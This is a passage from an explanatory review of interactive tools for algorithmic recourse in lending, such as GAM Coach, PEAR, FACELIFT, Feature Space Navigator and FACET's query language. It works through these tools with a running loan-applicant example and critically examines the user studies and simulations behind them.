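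Because of the bins, there are only finitely many changes worth considering. For each feature *i* and bin *b*, the tool works out in advance the points gained by moving to that bin, g, and the cost of the move, d. A yes-or-no variable v records whether a plan includes the move. The search is then an integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns are whole numbers:

minimise Σ d_ib · v_ib subject to Σ g_ib · v_ib ≥ shortfall, with at most one move per feature

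For models with joint scores, the full version has further variables that equal 1 only when a plan includes both moves of a pair.

Imagine that our lender's customers could choose only among these nine moves, priced as before:

| Feature | Small move | Medium move | Large move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | to 2.5: 2 points, cost 0.5 | to 3: 4 points, cost 1 | to 3.5: 6 points, cost 1.5 |
| Savings | to 5: 2 points, cost 0.4 | to 7: 4 points, cost 0.8 | to 9: 6 points, cost 1.2 |
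| Loan | to 5: 1 point, cost 0.2 | to 4: 2 points, cost 0.4 | to 2: 4 points, cost 0.8 |

The applicant is five points short. The cheapest selection that gains at least five is savings of 7 with a loan of 5, at a cost of 1. Each control in GAM Coach makes a small change to this program:

1. **Acceptable range.** The tool deletes every move outside the range. If she needs a loan of at least 4, the move to 2 disappears.
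2. **Difficulty.** She picks one of six labels for a feature, and the tool multiplies the cost of all its moves by 0.1 (very easy), 0.5 (easy), 1 (neutral), 2 (hard), 10 (very hard) or infinity (impossible). If she marks savings and the loan as hard, the cheapest plan becomes an income of 3 with a loan of 5.
3. **Number of features.** A further constraint, Σ v_ib ≤ p, allows at most *p* changes. With *p* = 1 and no other conditions, the answer is savings of 9.
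4. **Five plans.** The tool solves the program, forbids the combination it has just found and solves again, until it has five plans. In the example, the second plan is income 2.5, savings 5 and loan 5, at a cost of 1.1.

Five of the difficulty menu's labels are weights, but "impossible" is a hard limit because it deletes all of the feature's moves.

The procedure only guarantees that the five plans are the ones that require the least change. They may not be diverse, although Wang and colleagues describe them that way. For example, one plan could combine savings of 7 with a loan of 4, and another could combine savings of 7 with a loan of 5. An empty result is more informative than in ViCE because the program covers every change that could affect the score. If it has no solution, no combination within the user's limits would win approval.

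The starting weights still come from the data. For numeric features, the tool uses the MAD scaling of Wachter and colleagues. For categories, it gives a switch to a common value a lower weight than a switch to a rare one. On a dataset with 120 features, the tool produced a plan in half a second to three seconds in a web browser, fast enough for people to adjust a setting and look again. Users can also save a signed receipt that records the plan and a fingerprint of the model, as proof of what the lender offered.

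### What people did with the controls

Wang and colleagues recruited 50 US crowdworkers and analysed data from the 41 who correctly answered at least four of eight quiz questions about the tool. The model was trained on records from LendingClub, an online lender, and used 20 features. Each participant chose a refused applicant they felt comfortable pretending to be, then used the tool until they had saved at least one plan they found satisfactory. Together they saved 63 plans.

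| Control | How much participants used it |
|---|---|
| Difficulty | 49 of the 63 saved plans (77.78%) reflected at least one setting |
| Acceptable range | 44 of the 63 saved plans (69.84%) reflected at least one setting |
| Cap on changed features | 12 of 41 people lowered it from the default of four, seven to one feature and five to two |
| Trying out hypothetical values | 32 of 41 people |

Thirty-three participants settled on plans the tool generated from their own settings, and eight settled on the default plans. The median session had three rounds, and participants took an average of eight minutes and 38 seconds to find a satisfactory plan.

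The 33-to-8 split is weaker evidence for customisation than it looks. In a session with three rounds, ten of the fifteen plans came after the first batch, so someone choosing at random would pick a later plan two times out of three. Participants also knew that the researchers wanted them to explore. The study had no control group using a tool that offered new plans but no settings.

The study better supports the idea that people need different settings. Participants treated the loan amount as very easy to change in six of the saved plans and as impossible to change in nine. No default setting could have suited both groups of plans. The participants were only imagining their finances, but they still disagreed about the feature that saved plans changed most often.

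Saved plans changed 2.11 features on average. People said they chose plans that felt within their control, that asked for small changes or a tolerable compromise, or that would benefit them anyway. One participant liked a plan for lowering credit utilisation (the share of available credit in use) because it would be worthwhile even without the loan. None of the distance functions described so far includes such side benefits, and users can express them only crudely through difficulty labels, by marking a welcome change as "very easy".

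People rejected plans for the opposite reasons, and also when the advice made no sense to them. Seven of the 41 people said they found some suggestions strange. For instance, one person received a plan to ask for $13 more and another plan to ask for $1,613 less. Both suggestions correctly described the model, whose score did not rise or fall steadily with the loan amount. A user can hide such a suggestion by setting a limit, but this does not change how the model makes decisions.

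Participants often revised their settings straight away. Of those who set a difficulty, 28% immediately changed it on the same feature, mostly to a more extreme label. For ranges the figure was 88%, although some of those changes may come from people dragging a slider to the right spot. Many participants also tried out hypothetical values before setting conditions. They later set a preference on about half of the features they had tried, compared with 14% of the others.

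### Limits and weights compared directly

*Understanding the User Perception and Experience of Interactive Algorithmic Recourse Customization* (2024) tested limits and weights separately and together in a 2 × 2 within-subject design. Thirty participants each used four versions of a prototype in random order, with limits only, weights only, both, and neither. Limits locked a feature or restricted it to a range, while weights multiplied the penalty for changing it. For each request, the prototype returned up to three proposals for a refused LendingClub applicant described by eight features.

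Participants handled two applicants in each condition and could make up to five requests for each.

| Available controls | Found a useful proposal | Average number of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | 91.67% | 2.25 |
| Weights | 90% | 2.28 |
| Both | 95% | 2.12 |

With 30 people and two applicants each, every condition had 60 attempts, so these percentages correspond to 55, 54 and 57 successes. A difference of one to three attempts is weak evidence of which control works better. Participants' ratings of the proposals they chose also did not differ significantly between limits and weights. Either control led to more satisfying and more actionable proposals than having none, but required more mental effort.

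Participants reported more effort and frustration with weights alone than with limits alone. When limits became available alongside weights, the average use of weights fell by 1.19 per request (p = 0.003), and the weights people did set were smaller. Adding weights to limits had no significant effect on how people used the limits. One explanation is that people with only weights had been using large ones as makeshift locks. One participant said this in an interview and added that locking a feature gave more freedom.

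Twenty-three of the 30 participants questioned how the weights affected the results. One gave certain features a weight of 10 and found that the system changed them anyway. Weights are supposed to allow this, as the example with an income of 2.75 shows, but nothing on the screen made that obvious.

Weights can also confuse the user because each one multiplies a starting cost that she doesn't see. For numeric features, that cost again depends on the MADs. With the first lender's data from the opening example, raising income becomes the lowest-cost single change only if the applicant sets the savings weight above 2 and the loan weight above 1.5. With the second lender's data, the savings weight must be above 1 and the loan weight above 2. She could therefore enter the same weights at both lenders, with the same intention, and get different advice. A limit such as "savings of at most 7" means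 the same at both lenders.

Eleven of the 30 participants liked weights because they did not have to work out exact figures. Half preferred having both controls, but eight thought offering both was unnecessary.

Two features of the experiment may have put weights at a disadvantage. Participants played applicants from a profile, and it is easier to invent a fact ("my salary is fixed") than a rate of exchange between income and savings that they had never considered. The prototype also took up to 90 seconds to answer each request, which makes it tedious to learn what a weight does by changing it and seeing the result, the main way people learn this. The researchers' statistical models adjusted for the number of requests, but that cannot show how people would have felt about a fast system. Limits are plausibly less frustrating in other tools too, but the size of the advantage may differ in a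 tool like GAM Coach, which answers quickly and uses labels instead of numbers.

### Asking first or correcting afterwards

GAM Coach starts with five generic plans and lets the user correct them. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) call this post-hoc elicitation in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*. They argue for pre-hoc elicitation, which means asking people about their circumstances before generating recommendations, so that even the first one avoids features they cannot change. They also expect long rounds of correction to tire people and raise privacy concerns.

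They propose three levels of detail for the questions. People can sort features into those they can and cannot change, rank the changeable ones by difficulty, or give each a difficulty score. The last two call for a conversion into weights, and Budde and colleagues use a formula equivalent to this one:

w = w_min + (w_max − w_min) · ((s − 1) / (s_max − 1))^α

Here *s* is the feature's rank or score, where 1 is the easiest, and s_max is the highest value the person gave. The designer chooses the exponent α, which sets how the weights are spaced between the two extremes.

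The choice of α can change the advice even when the user's ranking stays the same. Suppose our applicant ranks income as easiest to change, savings second and the loan hardest, and that weights run from 1 to 3. The first lender's costs for the three single-feature remedies are 2.5 for income, 1.25 for savings and 1.67 for the loan. With α = 2, savings gets a weight of 1.5 and its remedy costs 1.88, so the system recommends that she save more. With α = 0.5, the weight is 2.41 and the cost rises to 3.02, above the 2.5 for income, so the system recommends that she earn more. Other systems infer the weights from the user's choices between options instead of asking for them.

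Asking first also assumes that people know their conditions before they have seen a plan. GAM Coach's users often set conditions on a feature after experimenting with it, which suggests that people form some preferences as they explore. An applicant who answers cautiously may also exclude too much. If she says at the start that her savings cannot go above 3.5, and the other limits leave her half a point short, she gets no plan, although she might have managed 4 if she had known what she would gain. Budde and colleagues accept that the two approaches can be combined by asking a few questions at the start and allowing corrections later.

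Their framework also helps distinguish two meanings of locking a feature. It uses a causal model, which describes how changing one feature affects others. Suppose each extra thousand of monthly income also adds one thousand to the applicant's savings. Raising her income to 3 would then bring her savings to 4 and her score to 12 + 4 − 6 = 10. This plan is acceptable if locking savings means "I cannot put more aside by my own effort", but not if it means "the value of savings may not change". GAM Coach treats features as independent, so it enforces the second meaning and would require an income of 3.25.

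### What personal limits cost

Budde and colleagues measured how recourse changes when people can act on fewer features. They used a partly synthetic loan dataset with four changeable features: income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. They let each simulated person change only a random subset of these.

The study compared two solvers. The exact solver uses the true causal relationships and searches a grid of possible actions for each person. It accepts only plausible results, meaning profiles at least as common in the data as the person's current one. The second, iCARMA, is a neural network that learns to produce recommendations directly. Its training favours plausible profiles but does not require them.

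| Features each person could act on | Exact solver: decision changed | iCARMA: decision changed | iCARMA: plausible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

With two features available, the exact solver found plausible recourse for only about half of people. iCARMA still returned an answer for almost everyone, but more than half of its answers described unusual profiles, as might happen if the whole change went into savings while income stayed low. These profiles may be hard to reach in practice, and models tend to be less reliable on cases unlike their training data. Someone who saw only the success rate would prefer iCARMA and not notice that tighter limits had made its advice worse.

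The average cost of a recommendation rose only slightly as the limits tightened. For the exact solver, it went from 0.057 with four features to 0.077 with one. But the average covers only people for whom the solver found a recommendation, so the small rise doesn't reflect those whose limits left them without recourse.

The exact solver's success rate stayed at 95.9% with weights, because weights do not rule out any changes. For the same reason, they reduced unwanted advice but did not eliminate it. The exact solver recommended changing people's least preferred features in 61.4% of cases without weights and in 38.7% to 49.2% with them, depending on α. If some of those people had ranked a feature last because they could not change it, the advice would have been useless to them.

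With iCARMA, that share fell much further, from 85.2% to between 2.9% and 4.4%. But the proportion of plausible results also fell, from 88.6% to between 53.2% and 63.1%. Budde and colleagues describe weights as having milder trade-offs than limits. That is true of the success rate, but iCARMA's plausibility was about as low with weights as with randomly drawn limits (60%).

Personal limits can also reveal unfairness that an average over all applicants would hide. In another simulation, Budde and colleagues assigned race at random, so it was unrelated to income, savings or the lender's decision. Each applicant could change two features. These were likely to be income and savings for most white applicants, and loan amount and duration for most non-white applicants. An analysis that let everyone change all four features showed no gap caused by race. With the personal limits, non-white applicants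 faced recourse that took more effort and was less plausible.

All these limits and preferences came from random draws or from scenarios the researchers made up. The results show how quickly recourse can disappear as people rule out features, but not how many features real applicants would rule out.

### Reusing a search when limits change

Most systems start a new search each time a user changes a limit. *UGCE* (Fragkathoulas and Pitoura, 2025) proposes continuing the old one. It uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate counterfactuals and improves it over many generations by combining and altering the better ones. A candidate gains a point if it changes the model's decision and loses one if it doesn't. It also loses smaller amounts for large changes and for each feature changed.

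When the user sets a new limit, the method keeps the candidates that satisfy it and repairs only the others. Suppose the population for our applicant includes one candidate with income 3.25 and everything else unchanged, and another with savings 7 and a loan of 5. If she caps her income at 2.5, the second candidate stays as it is. The method could repair the first by lowering its income to 2.5. The repaired candidate would score 7 and no longer get approval, but the search could build on it.

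Fragkathoulas and Pitoura compared reuse with a full restart on five datasets, using only locked features as limits. The times cover all the unfavourable decisions in each test set.

| Dataset | Restart: time | Restart: success | Reuse: time | Reuse: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 22.44 s | 98.81% | 18.27 s | 95.36% |
| HELOC (home-equity credit) | 36.55 s | 99.46% | 31.24 s | 92.43% |
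| COMPAS (reoffending) | 39.42 s | 93.11% | 28.82 s | 47.86% |
| Adult (income) | 4.17 min | 99.56% | 2.67 min | 79.55% |
| AdultCA (income, 2023 data) | 58.35 min | 99.99% | 21.62 min | 57.35% |

Reuse was always faster, but on AdultCA it found no counterfactual for more than 40% of people, although a restart could find one for nearly all of them. Fragkathoulas and Pitoura attribute the failures to the search getting stuck in a local optimum, because the population has gathered around a solution that the new limit rules out.

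The starting point may also matter. A full restart began with real cases from the data that already had the desired decision. A separate test instead replaced the whole population with random candidates near the original case after each change of limits. This was slower than repair on every dataset. Its success rate on AdultCA was just as low, at 57.48%, so old candidates cannot be the only cause of the low success rate.

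Comparing different limits on the same feature also suggests that the search misses valid solutions. On German Credit, the method succeeded in 92.86% of cases when the feature was locked but in only 53.57% when it could move in one direction. If a direction limit also lets the feature stay unchanged, every solution under the lock is also valid under the direction limit, so the success rate should not have fallen.

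A false "nothing found" could harm an applicant more than a short delay, and reuse may save very little time. Assuming the cases on AdultCA ran one after another, a restart took about 0.17 seconds per person and reuse took about 0.06. A system could try reuse first and restart whenever it finds nothing, which would add a fraction of a second and recover most of the missing explanations. Fragkathoulas and Pitoura did not test that combination, or any version of the method with users.

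## Finding a suitable explanation by comparing and exploring

A person can set limits and weights only if she knows what they are. Our loan applicant may not be able to tell how hard it would be to save another $5,000 until she sees that plan next to one that requires a raise. Two kinds of tools suit people like her. In guided choice, the system shows her a few options and infers her weights from her choices, a method researchers call preference elicitation. In free exploration, she changes the features herself and sees how the decision responds.

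### How PEAR learns from choices

De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation*, designed a guided method called PEAR. It relies on the idea that people can often say which of two plans they prefer even when they cannot put a number on either. PEAR begins with a probability distribution over the weights a user might have, and then repeats four steps:

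1. Search for plans that would reverse the decision, and show the user a small set of them, typically two to four.
2. Let the user pick the one she prefers.
3. Raise the probability of weights that make her choice likely, and lower the probability of the others.
4. Apply the first action of the chosen plan to her profile, so that the next question starts from there. If that action already reverses the decision, return to her original profile.

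After a set number of rounds, PEAR averages the weights over the final distribution and searches for the lowest-cost sequence of actions under those weights. The user can also stop early if she likes one of the plans shown.

The output is a sequence because some changes make others easier or harder. A degree, for example, may make it easier to get a better-paid job. PEAR uses this formula for the cost of changing feature *k*:

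cost = w_k · |change in k| + Σ w_jk · s_j

The sum runs over the features *j* that affect how hard *k* is to change, and s_j is the current value of each. Suppose two features are both 1 and must rise to 2, with weights of 1 on the first, 0.5 on the second and 1 on the link from the first to the second. Changing the first and then the second costs 1 + 2.5 = 3.5. The reverse order costs 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. PEAR looks for good sequences with a tree search, which builds plans one action at a time. A trained neural network guides the search towards promising actions.

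### One update by hand

PEAR's distribution covers infinitely many sets of weights, but two are enough to show how an update works. We assume the two are equally likely at first and ignore the loan amount.

| Candidate | Income weight | Savings weight | Cost of income to 3.25 | Cost of savings to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises are hard to get | 4 | 0.6 | 5 | 3 |
| Saving is hard | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

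The income plan takes an average effort of 3 and the savings plan takes 4, so PEAR would recommend that the applicant earn more if it asked her no questions. Instead, it shows her both plans, and she picks the savings plan.

PEAR assumes that people usually pick the cheaper option but sometimes don't:

P(pick plan i) = exp(−λ · cost_i) / Σ_j exp(−λ · cost_j)

A larger λ means more consistent choices. With λ = 0.5, the probability that she picks savings is 0.731 if raises are hard for her and 0.119 if saving is hard. By Bayes' rule, the first candidate's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.731 / (0.731 + 0.119) = 0.86. The average costs are now 4.44 for the income plan and 3.28 for the savings plan, so the recommendation switches to saving. The second candidate still has a probability of 0.14, and later answers can raise that probability if she picked the wrong plan by mistake.

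PEAR chooses which plans to show by estimating how well the user would do if she could pick the best plan in the set. Before the update, her best plan would take an effort of 3 under the first candidate and 1 under the second, an average of 2. That is better than the 3 she could expect from the best single plan. Offering a choice between an income of 3.25 and an income of 3.5 would add nothing by this measure, because the lower income takes less effort under both candidates. PEAR builds the set one plan at a time, always adding the plan that improves this average most.

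The questions have no "neither" option, which is a problem if, as Budde and colleagues warn, the first plans include changes that the user cannot make. Suppose the applicant's salary is fixed and she needs a loan of at least 4. If PEAR offers her a choice between an income of 3.25 and a loan of 1, neither option works for her, but PEAR will still use her choice as evidence about her weights.

### Ruling out weights instead of reweighting them

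PEAR works best with a diagram showing which features affect the cost of changing others. *Cost-Adaptive Recourse Recommendation by Adaptive Preference Elicitation* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2024) does not use one. It defines the cost of moving from x₀ to x as (x − x₀)ᵀA(x − x₀), where *A* is a matrix of weights whose off-diagonal entries express whether two changes are easier or harder to make together. Because the formula squares the changes, the lowest-cost plan under the lender's rule can combine several small changes instead of making one large one.

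The method starts with every possible matrix and uses each answer to rule out matrices that are inconsistent with it by more than a small margin. It then finds the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the remaining set and asks the question whose dividing line passes closest to that centre. Either answer should remove a large part of the set.

This usually means comparing two options with nearly equal costs at the centre. If one option had ten times the cost of the other, almost every remaining matrix would predict the same answer, and the system would learn little. Nguyen and colleagues also use this to save computation, by sorting the options by cost and checking only neighbours. For 1,000 options, that means 999 pairs instead of 499,500.

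The options are past cases that received the desired decision, so a user may have to compare two whole profiles that differ in many features. A mistaken answer can also do more harm than in PEAR, because it may rule out her true weights altogether. The margin gives some protection against this, and Nguyen and colleagues add an extension for inconsistent answers.

### What PEAR gained in simulations

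De Toni and colleagues tested PEAR on two datasets, Adult (income) and GiveMeSomeCredit (loans). For each dataset, they drew 300 people from everyone with an unfavourable decision and another 300 from the quarter with the lowest scores. The most informative comparison is with FARE, a search method that PEAR extends and that does not adapt to the user.

| Group | FARE: decision reversed | PEAR: decision reversed | FARE: average cost | PEAR: average cost |
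|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, all | 90% | 100% | 285.63 | 146.54 |
| Adult, lowest scores | 71% | 99% | 438.97 | 301.13 |
| GiveMeSomeCredit, all | 86% | 89% | 161.77 | 100.19 |
| GiveMeSomeCredit, lowest scores | 47% | 58% | 319.46 | 262.23 |

After ten questions to imperfectly consistent users, PEAR produced plans with costs 18% to 49% lower than FARE's. Its higher success rates must come from differences in the search rather than from the questions, because knowing someone's weights cannot create recourse where none exists.

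Another measure isolates the effect of the questions. It is 1 for the plan PEAR would return without asking anything and 0 for the plan it would return if it knew the user's true weights. After ten questions, it was between 0.09 and 0.40 on Adult and between 0.15 and 0.45 on GiveMeSomeCredit. The lowest scores came from sets of four plans and perfectly consistent users. These scores show that the questions removed more than half of the avoidable cost. They don't show that PEAR's plans cost at least 50% less than generic ones, as De Toni and colleagues conclude. If a generic plan costs 100 and the ideal one 80, a score of 0.45 corresponds to a cost of 89.

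All the users were simulated. The researchers drew their weights from a mixture of six bell curves, the same kind of distribution that PEAR starts from, and generated their answers with choice rules like the one above. The results therefore show that PEAR can recover people's weights when their behavior fits its assumptions. When one test broke an assumption by removing all the links between costs, PEAR's plans for the broader groups cost 18% more on Adult and 6% more on GiveMeSomeCredit. De Toni and colleagues say that a test with real users is still missing, partly because it is hard to stage a situation in which people feel that a machine has treated them unfairly.

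### Learned weights and real people

Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, tested whether weights learned from people's choices predict later choices. They used a fixed list of questions, a simpler method than PEAR. Their 41 participants, recruited largely through a university and personal contacts, each had two interviews of about an hour.

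In the first interview, participants imagined 25 loan refusals and chose between two remedies for each. The researchers then estimated a set of weights for each person. In the second interview, each of 15 new refusals came with two remedies, one closer by ordinary distance and the other less burdensome under the participant's own weights. Participants chose the less burdensome remedy 80.2% of the time, and only two of the 41 chose it in fewer than half of their cases.

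In an earlier pilot with 20 crowdworkers, the researchers guessed one set of weights for everyone. Participants chose the remedy those weights favoured only 36.29% of the time, so the guess did worse than using no weights. Participants also ranked the features differently. Two agreed that the loan amount was the easiest to change, but one put credit score second and the other put it last.

This is good evidence that choices between pairs reveal something stable about people, at least across two interviews about imaginary loans. It is less clear that each person needs separate weights. A common set of weights fitted to all 41 participants' answers would have been a fairer comparison than the researchers' guess, but the researchers didn't report that comparison. Twenty-five questions is also a lot to ask of someone who wants to know why a bank turned her down.

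The second interview also revealed limits that weights cannot express. The interviewer took a remedy the participant had accepted and kept increasing the change it required until the participant switched to the alternative or rejected both. One person would not consider any remedy that needed a credit score above 780, and another could not raise their income by more than 20% without changing jobs. Choudhury and colleagues suggest asking people for such limits directly and using learned weights only to rank the remaining remedies. Our applicant would then enter her minimum loan of 4 first, and every question would compare plans she could use.

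### A guided interface and an exploratory one

In *Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse*, Esfahani, De Toni and colleagues (2024) built a guided interface on a method like PEAR. It shows one plan at a time. The user rates the plan on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "Great", then says how achievable each change in it would be. She can also give an acceptable range, but only for features in the plan. She then accepts the plan or requests another.

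Esfahani and colleagues thought that a restricted, step-by-step process might spare people an overwhelming number of choices while still letting them probe the model. They compared it with an exploratory interface modelled on GAM Coach, which offers one or more plans and lets users set conditions on any changeable feature, but doesn't learn from their answers.

Twelve participants, recruited from university students and their contacts, used both interfaces in random order. Each played a different fictional loan applicant for each interface. The model used 104 features, of which 31 could change. Afterwards, participants rated each interface on six qualities, such as efficiency and ease of use, answering one question per quality.

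None of the differences in ratings was statistically significant. Some participants commented that the guided interface was quicker, and one said the exploratory one "took too much time and confused me". Others found it more exciting to have several plans and more control, but the researchers observed that nobody used the extra control for elaborate experiments.

Esfahani and colleagues also suggest that extra time improves people's opinion of a guided interface and worsens their opinion of an exploratory one, but the correlations behind the second claim could easily be chance. With 12 people, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.58 to be significant at the usual level. The correlation between time and ease of use in the guided interface is 0.73, while the negative correlations they give for attractiveness, ease of use and dependability in the exploratory interface are between −0.12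 and −0.32.

The role-play is a deeper problem. The researchers used fictional characters partly to keep participants' own attitudes to lending out of the results, but preference elicitation is supposed to learn those attitudes. The study therefore can't show whether the guided interface found plans that suited anyone. The researchers recommend combining the two approaches, which is plausible, but 12 participants are too few to support the recommendation.

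### Paths that branch and converge

So far, the user has compared either destinations or different plans for reaching a single destination. But people carry out plans over months, during which a raise may fall through or a car may break down. Sokol and colleagues therefore compare the routes to different counterfactuals and ask how easily a person could switch from one to another. They call the whole set of routes the explanatory multiverse.

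Suppose our applicant has to choose her first step this week. She can start saving, or spend her $3,000 on a course that begins on Monday and should lead to a job paying $4,000 a month. In a graph of her options, each point is a situation and each arrow is a step she can take.

| First step | Where it leads | Arrows from there to approval |
|---|---|---|
| Save 2 more | Income 2, savings 5, loan 6 (score 7) | Income to 2.75, savings to 8, or loan to 3 |
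| Pay for the course | Income 2, savings 0, loan 6 (score 2) | Income to 4 |

At the start, she has four ways to get approval. Sokol and colleagues define three properties that describe what happens to them:

- **Agency** is the number of different options open to her at a given point. She has three after saving and one after paying for the course.
- **Loss of opportunity** is the share of options that a step puts out of reach unless she backtracks. Saving costs her one of the four, because she misses the course. Paying for the course costs her the other three, because she would first have to replace the money she spent.
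- **Choice complexity** is the loss of opportunity that builds up along a route, and it is lower when she can put off committing herself. If she keeps saving until she has 7, she can still finish in three ways: raise her income to 2.25, save 1 more or borrow 1 less.

Opportunity potential combines these ideas in a single measure. It is the fraction of the route to one counterfactual that also brings the person closer to a second. For straight routes, it equals (a · b) / (a · a), limited to values between 0 and 1, where *a* and *b* are the vectors of changes that lead to the first and second counterfactuals.

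Two of the applicant's options are savings of 8 with the loan unchanged and savings of 7 with a loan of 5. Along the route to the first option, savings rise by 5. The initial four-fifths of that rise also bring her closer to the second option, so the value is 0.8. The value is 0 for the route to an income of 3.25, which brings her no closer to either option. The measure depends on direction. Every step along the route to the second option also brings her closer to the first, so the value for that route is 1.

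Sokol and colleagues implemented the idea in a tool called FACELIFT. It links each case in a dataset to its 20 nearest neighbours (10 for the medical images) and finds the shortest routes through these links to cases with the desired decision. It then returns whichever of the five or ten closest counterfactuals has the highest opportunity potential. An older method, FACE, uses the same kind of graph but returns the closest counterfactual.

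| Dataset | FACE: distance | FACELIFT: distance | FACE: opportunity potential | FACELIFT: opportunity potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 2.16 | 2.40 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Adult | 3.59 | 3.71 | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| Credit Default | 1.10 | 1.28 | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| Handwritten digits (1 to 9) | 79.33 | 105.97 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| Chest X-rays | 23.15 | 29.75 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Breast ultrasound | 28.58 | 33.54 | 0.31 | 0.57 |

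With five candidates, FACELIFT's counterfactuals were 3% to 34% further away than FACE's. Two other methods don't have to follow a path through real cases, and on every dataset at least one of them found closer counterfactuals than FACE did. On German Credit and Credit Default, the closest were less than half as far away as FACELIFT's.

FACELIFT's higher opportunity potential is unsurprising, since it is the only method that selects for that measure. The comparison also seems to favour it because the other methods' alternatives had to lie at least a minimum distance apart, whereas FACELIFT's were its lower-ranked candidates. If those candidates lie close together, most of the route to one will also lead towards the others, and the score will be high even though the person has little real choice.

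The tests on the three tabular datasets did not constrain how features could change, so they did not include irreversible steps like paying for the course. The tests also involved no people, and it remains unknown whether applicants would accept a longer route in return for more ways to switch to a different one.

### Moving one slider at a time

Feature Space Navigator leaves the whole search to the user. *User-Driven Counterfactual Generator* (Beretta, Cappuccio and Marchiori Manerba, 2023) introduced the design, and *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) gives the fullest account of it. The interface has a slider for each numeric feature, and the colour at each position shows the score the model would give if only that feature changed. When the user moves one slider, the interface recolours all of them to reflect the new values, and she continues until she is satisfied. There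 is no cost function, because she judges for herself how difficult each change would be.

The colours first show our applicant that she would be approved with an income of at least 3.25, savings of at least 8, or a loan of 1. She thinks she could save 6, so she moves the savings slider there. The loan slider now shows approval at 4 or below, which is enough for the car. She has found a suitable plan without stating a limit or a weight. Beretta describes a similar session with German Credit data, in which a user reduces the loan amount, sees that this isn't enough, and then gets approval by changing the loan's duration.

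The interface is fast because it checks few points. With 20 positions on each of three sliders, it needs 60 predictions, whereas checking every combination would take 8,000. Beretta and colleagues point out that the user can reach any combination through successive moves. At each step, however, she sees only the combinations that differ from her current position in one feature.

Like ViCE's step-by-step search, this can miss changes that help only in combination. Suppose the lender also runs a special offer that approves anyone with savings of at least 5 and a loan of at most 4. The applicant could qualify by saving 2 more and borrowing 2 less. The sliders don't show this at the start, because neither change triggers the offer on its own. She would discover it only if she happened to move one slider to a position that still shows a refusal and then looked at the other. This problem doesn't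 arise with the lender's ordinary rule, but it may be common in models with many interactions between features.

The interface could also check pairs of features, but with 20 features and 20 positions each, this would take 76,000 predictions, compared with 400 for the sliders. It would also have to display 190 pairs readably. A guided system could instead search for combinations in the background and suggest one when the user seems stuck.

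Beretta also acknowledges that users can set combinations that make no sense in real life, and that exploring by hand becomes tiring as the number of features grows. How often users run into these problems is unknown. Beretta and colleagues called a user study necessary in 2023, and Beretta's thesis still lists it as future work.

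## Languages for stating which explanations are wanted

The tools described so far offer users a fixed set of controls. Our loan applicant can lock her income or cap her savings, but she can't require that her savings and loan together cover a car that costs 11, because none of the controls relates one feature to another. She would have to go through the suggested plans herself and discard the ones that fall short.

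An explanation query language is a formal language for stating which properties a requested explanation must have. The user specifies the type of explanation required and the system searches for it, an approach called explanation from specification. Users can combine conditions in ways the designers never listed. They can also reuse queries. For example, an adviser can save a query and run it again for the next loan applicant, or after the lender retrains its model. Because each condition has an exact meaning, a program can check whether an answer meets the request.

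### The applicant's request in FACET

FACET, the system that stores counterfactual regions of tree ensembles in advance, has a query language modelled on SQL, the standard database language. VanNostrand and colleagues treat the stored regions as rows in a table, so asking for an explanation means searching the table.

Our applicant cannot change her income of 2, can save at most 7 and needs a loan of at least 4. Suppose she also wants some leeway in savings and the loan, and minds a change to the loan twice as much as an equal change to her savings. With the lender's rule standing in for a tree ensemble, her request would look like this:

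```
SELECT TOP 2 * FROM Regions(lender) AS R
WHERE R.Class = approved
WITH UNALTERED FEATURES: R.Income
WITH WHAT-IF SPECULATION R.Savings <= 7 AND R.Loan >= 4
ROBUST BY R.Widths >= (0, 0.3, 0.3)
ORDER BY Distance(applicant) WITH WEIGHTS (1, 1, 2)
```

The `WHERE` line keeps only regions in which the model approves every combination. The other operators express her circumstances:

- `WITH UNALTERED FEATURES` drops any region that does not include her current income. She can use it for things she cannot change and for things she would rather not change.
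- `WITH WHAT-IF SPECULATION` sets limits on other features. It also accepts a value she does not have yet, such as an income of 2.2, to see what a raise would make possible.
- `ROBUST BY` sets a minimum width for each range. Hers is zero for income, because her salary is certain.
- `ORDER BY` with `WITH WEIGHTS` sorts the remaining regions by how much change they require, using her preference weights. `SELECT TOP 2` keeps the best two.

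Imagine that the collection holds only five regions, and that a region passes the what-if limits only if its ranges lie entirely within them.

| Region | Income | Savings | Loan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.2–2.5 | 5.7–7 | 4–4.5 | Dropped: excludes her income |
| B | 2–2.4 | 8–9 | 5–6 | Dropped: needs savings above 7 |
| C | 2–2.2 | 6.9–7 | 4–4.9 | Dropped: savings range only 0.1 wide |
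| D | 2–2.3 | 6.3–6.9 | 4–4.3 | Kept |
| E | 2–2.3 | 6.7–7 | 4.2–4.7 | Kept |

The nearest point of region E has savings of 6.7 and a loan of 4.7, so its weighted distance is 3.7 + 2 × 1.3 = 6.3 at her weights. Region D's is 3.3 + 2 × 1.7 = 6.7, so E comes first. If she had doubled the weight on savings instead, D would have come first, with 8.3 to E's 8.7. If she replaces the locked income with a hypothetical 2.2, region A joins the list, and she learns that a small raise would reduce the lowest savings figure listed from 6.3 to 5.7.

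### How the index makes answers fast

A real collection may hold many regions with dozens of features, and comparing each region with every condition would take too long for someone moving a slider. FACET's index, COREX, does part of the comparison in advance. It cuts each feature's scale at several split values, placed so that about the same number of regions fall between neighboring splits. For every split it stores two bitvectors, strings of zeros and ones with one digit per region. A 1 means that the region's upper end lies above the split in the first bitvector, and that its lower end lies below the split in the second.

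Suppose there are splits at savings of 7.5 and income of 2.1. The applicant's savings cannot exceed 7 and her income is 2, so a useful region must start below both splits.

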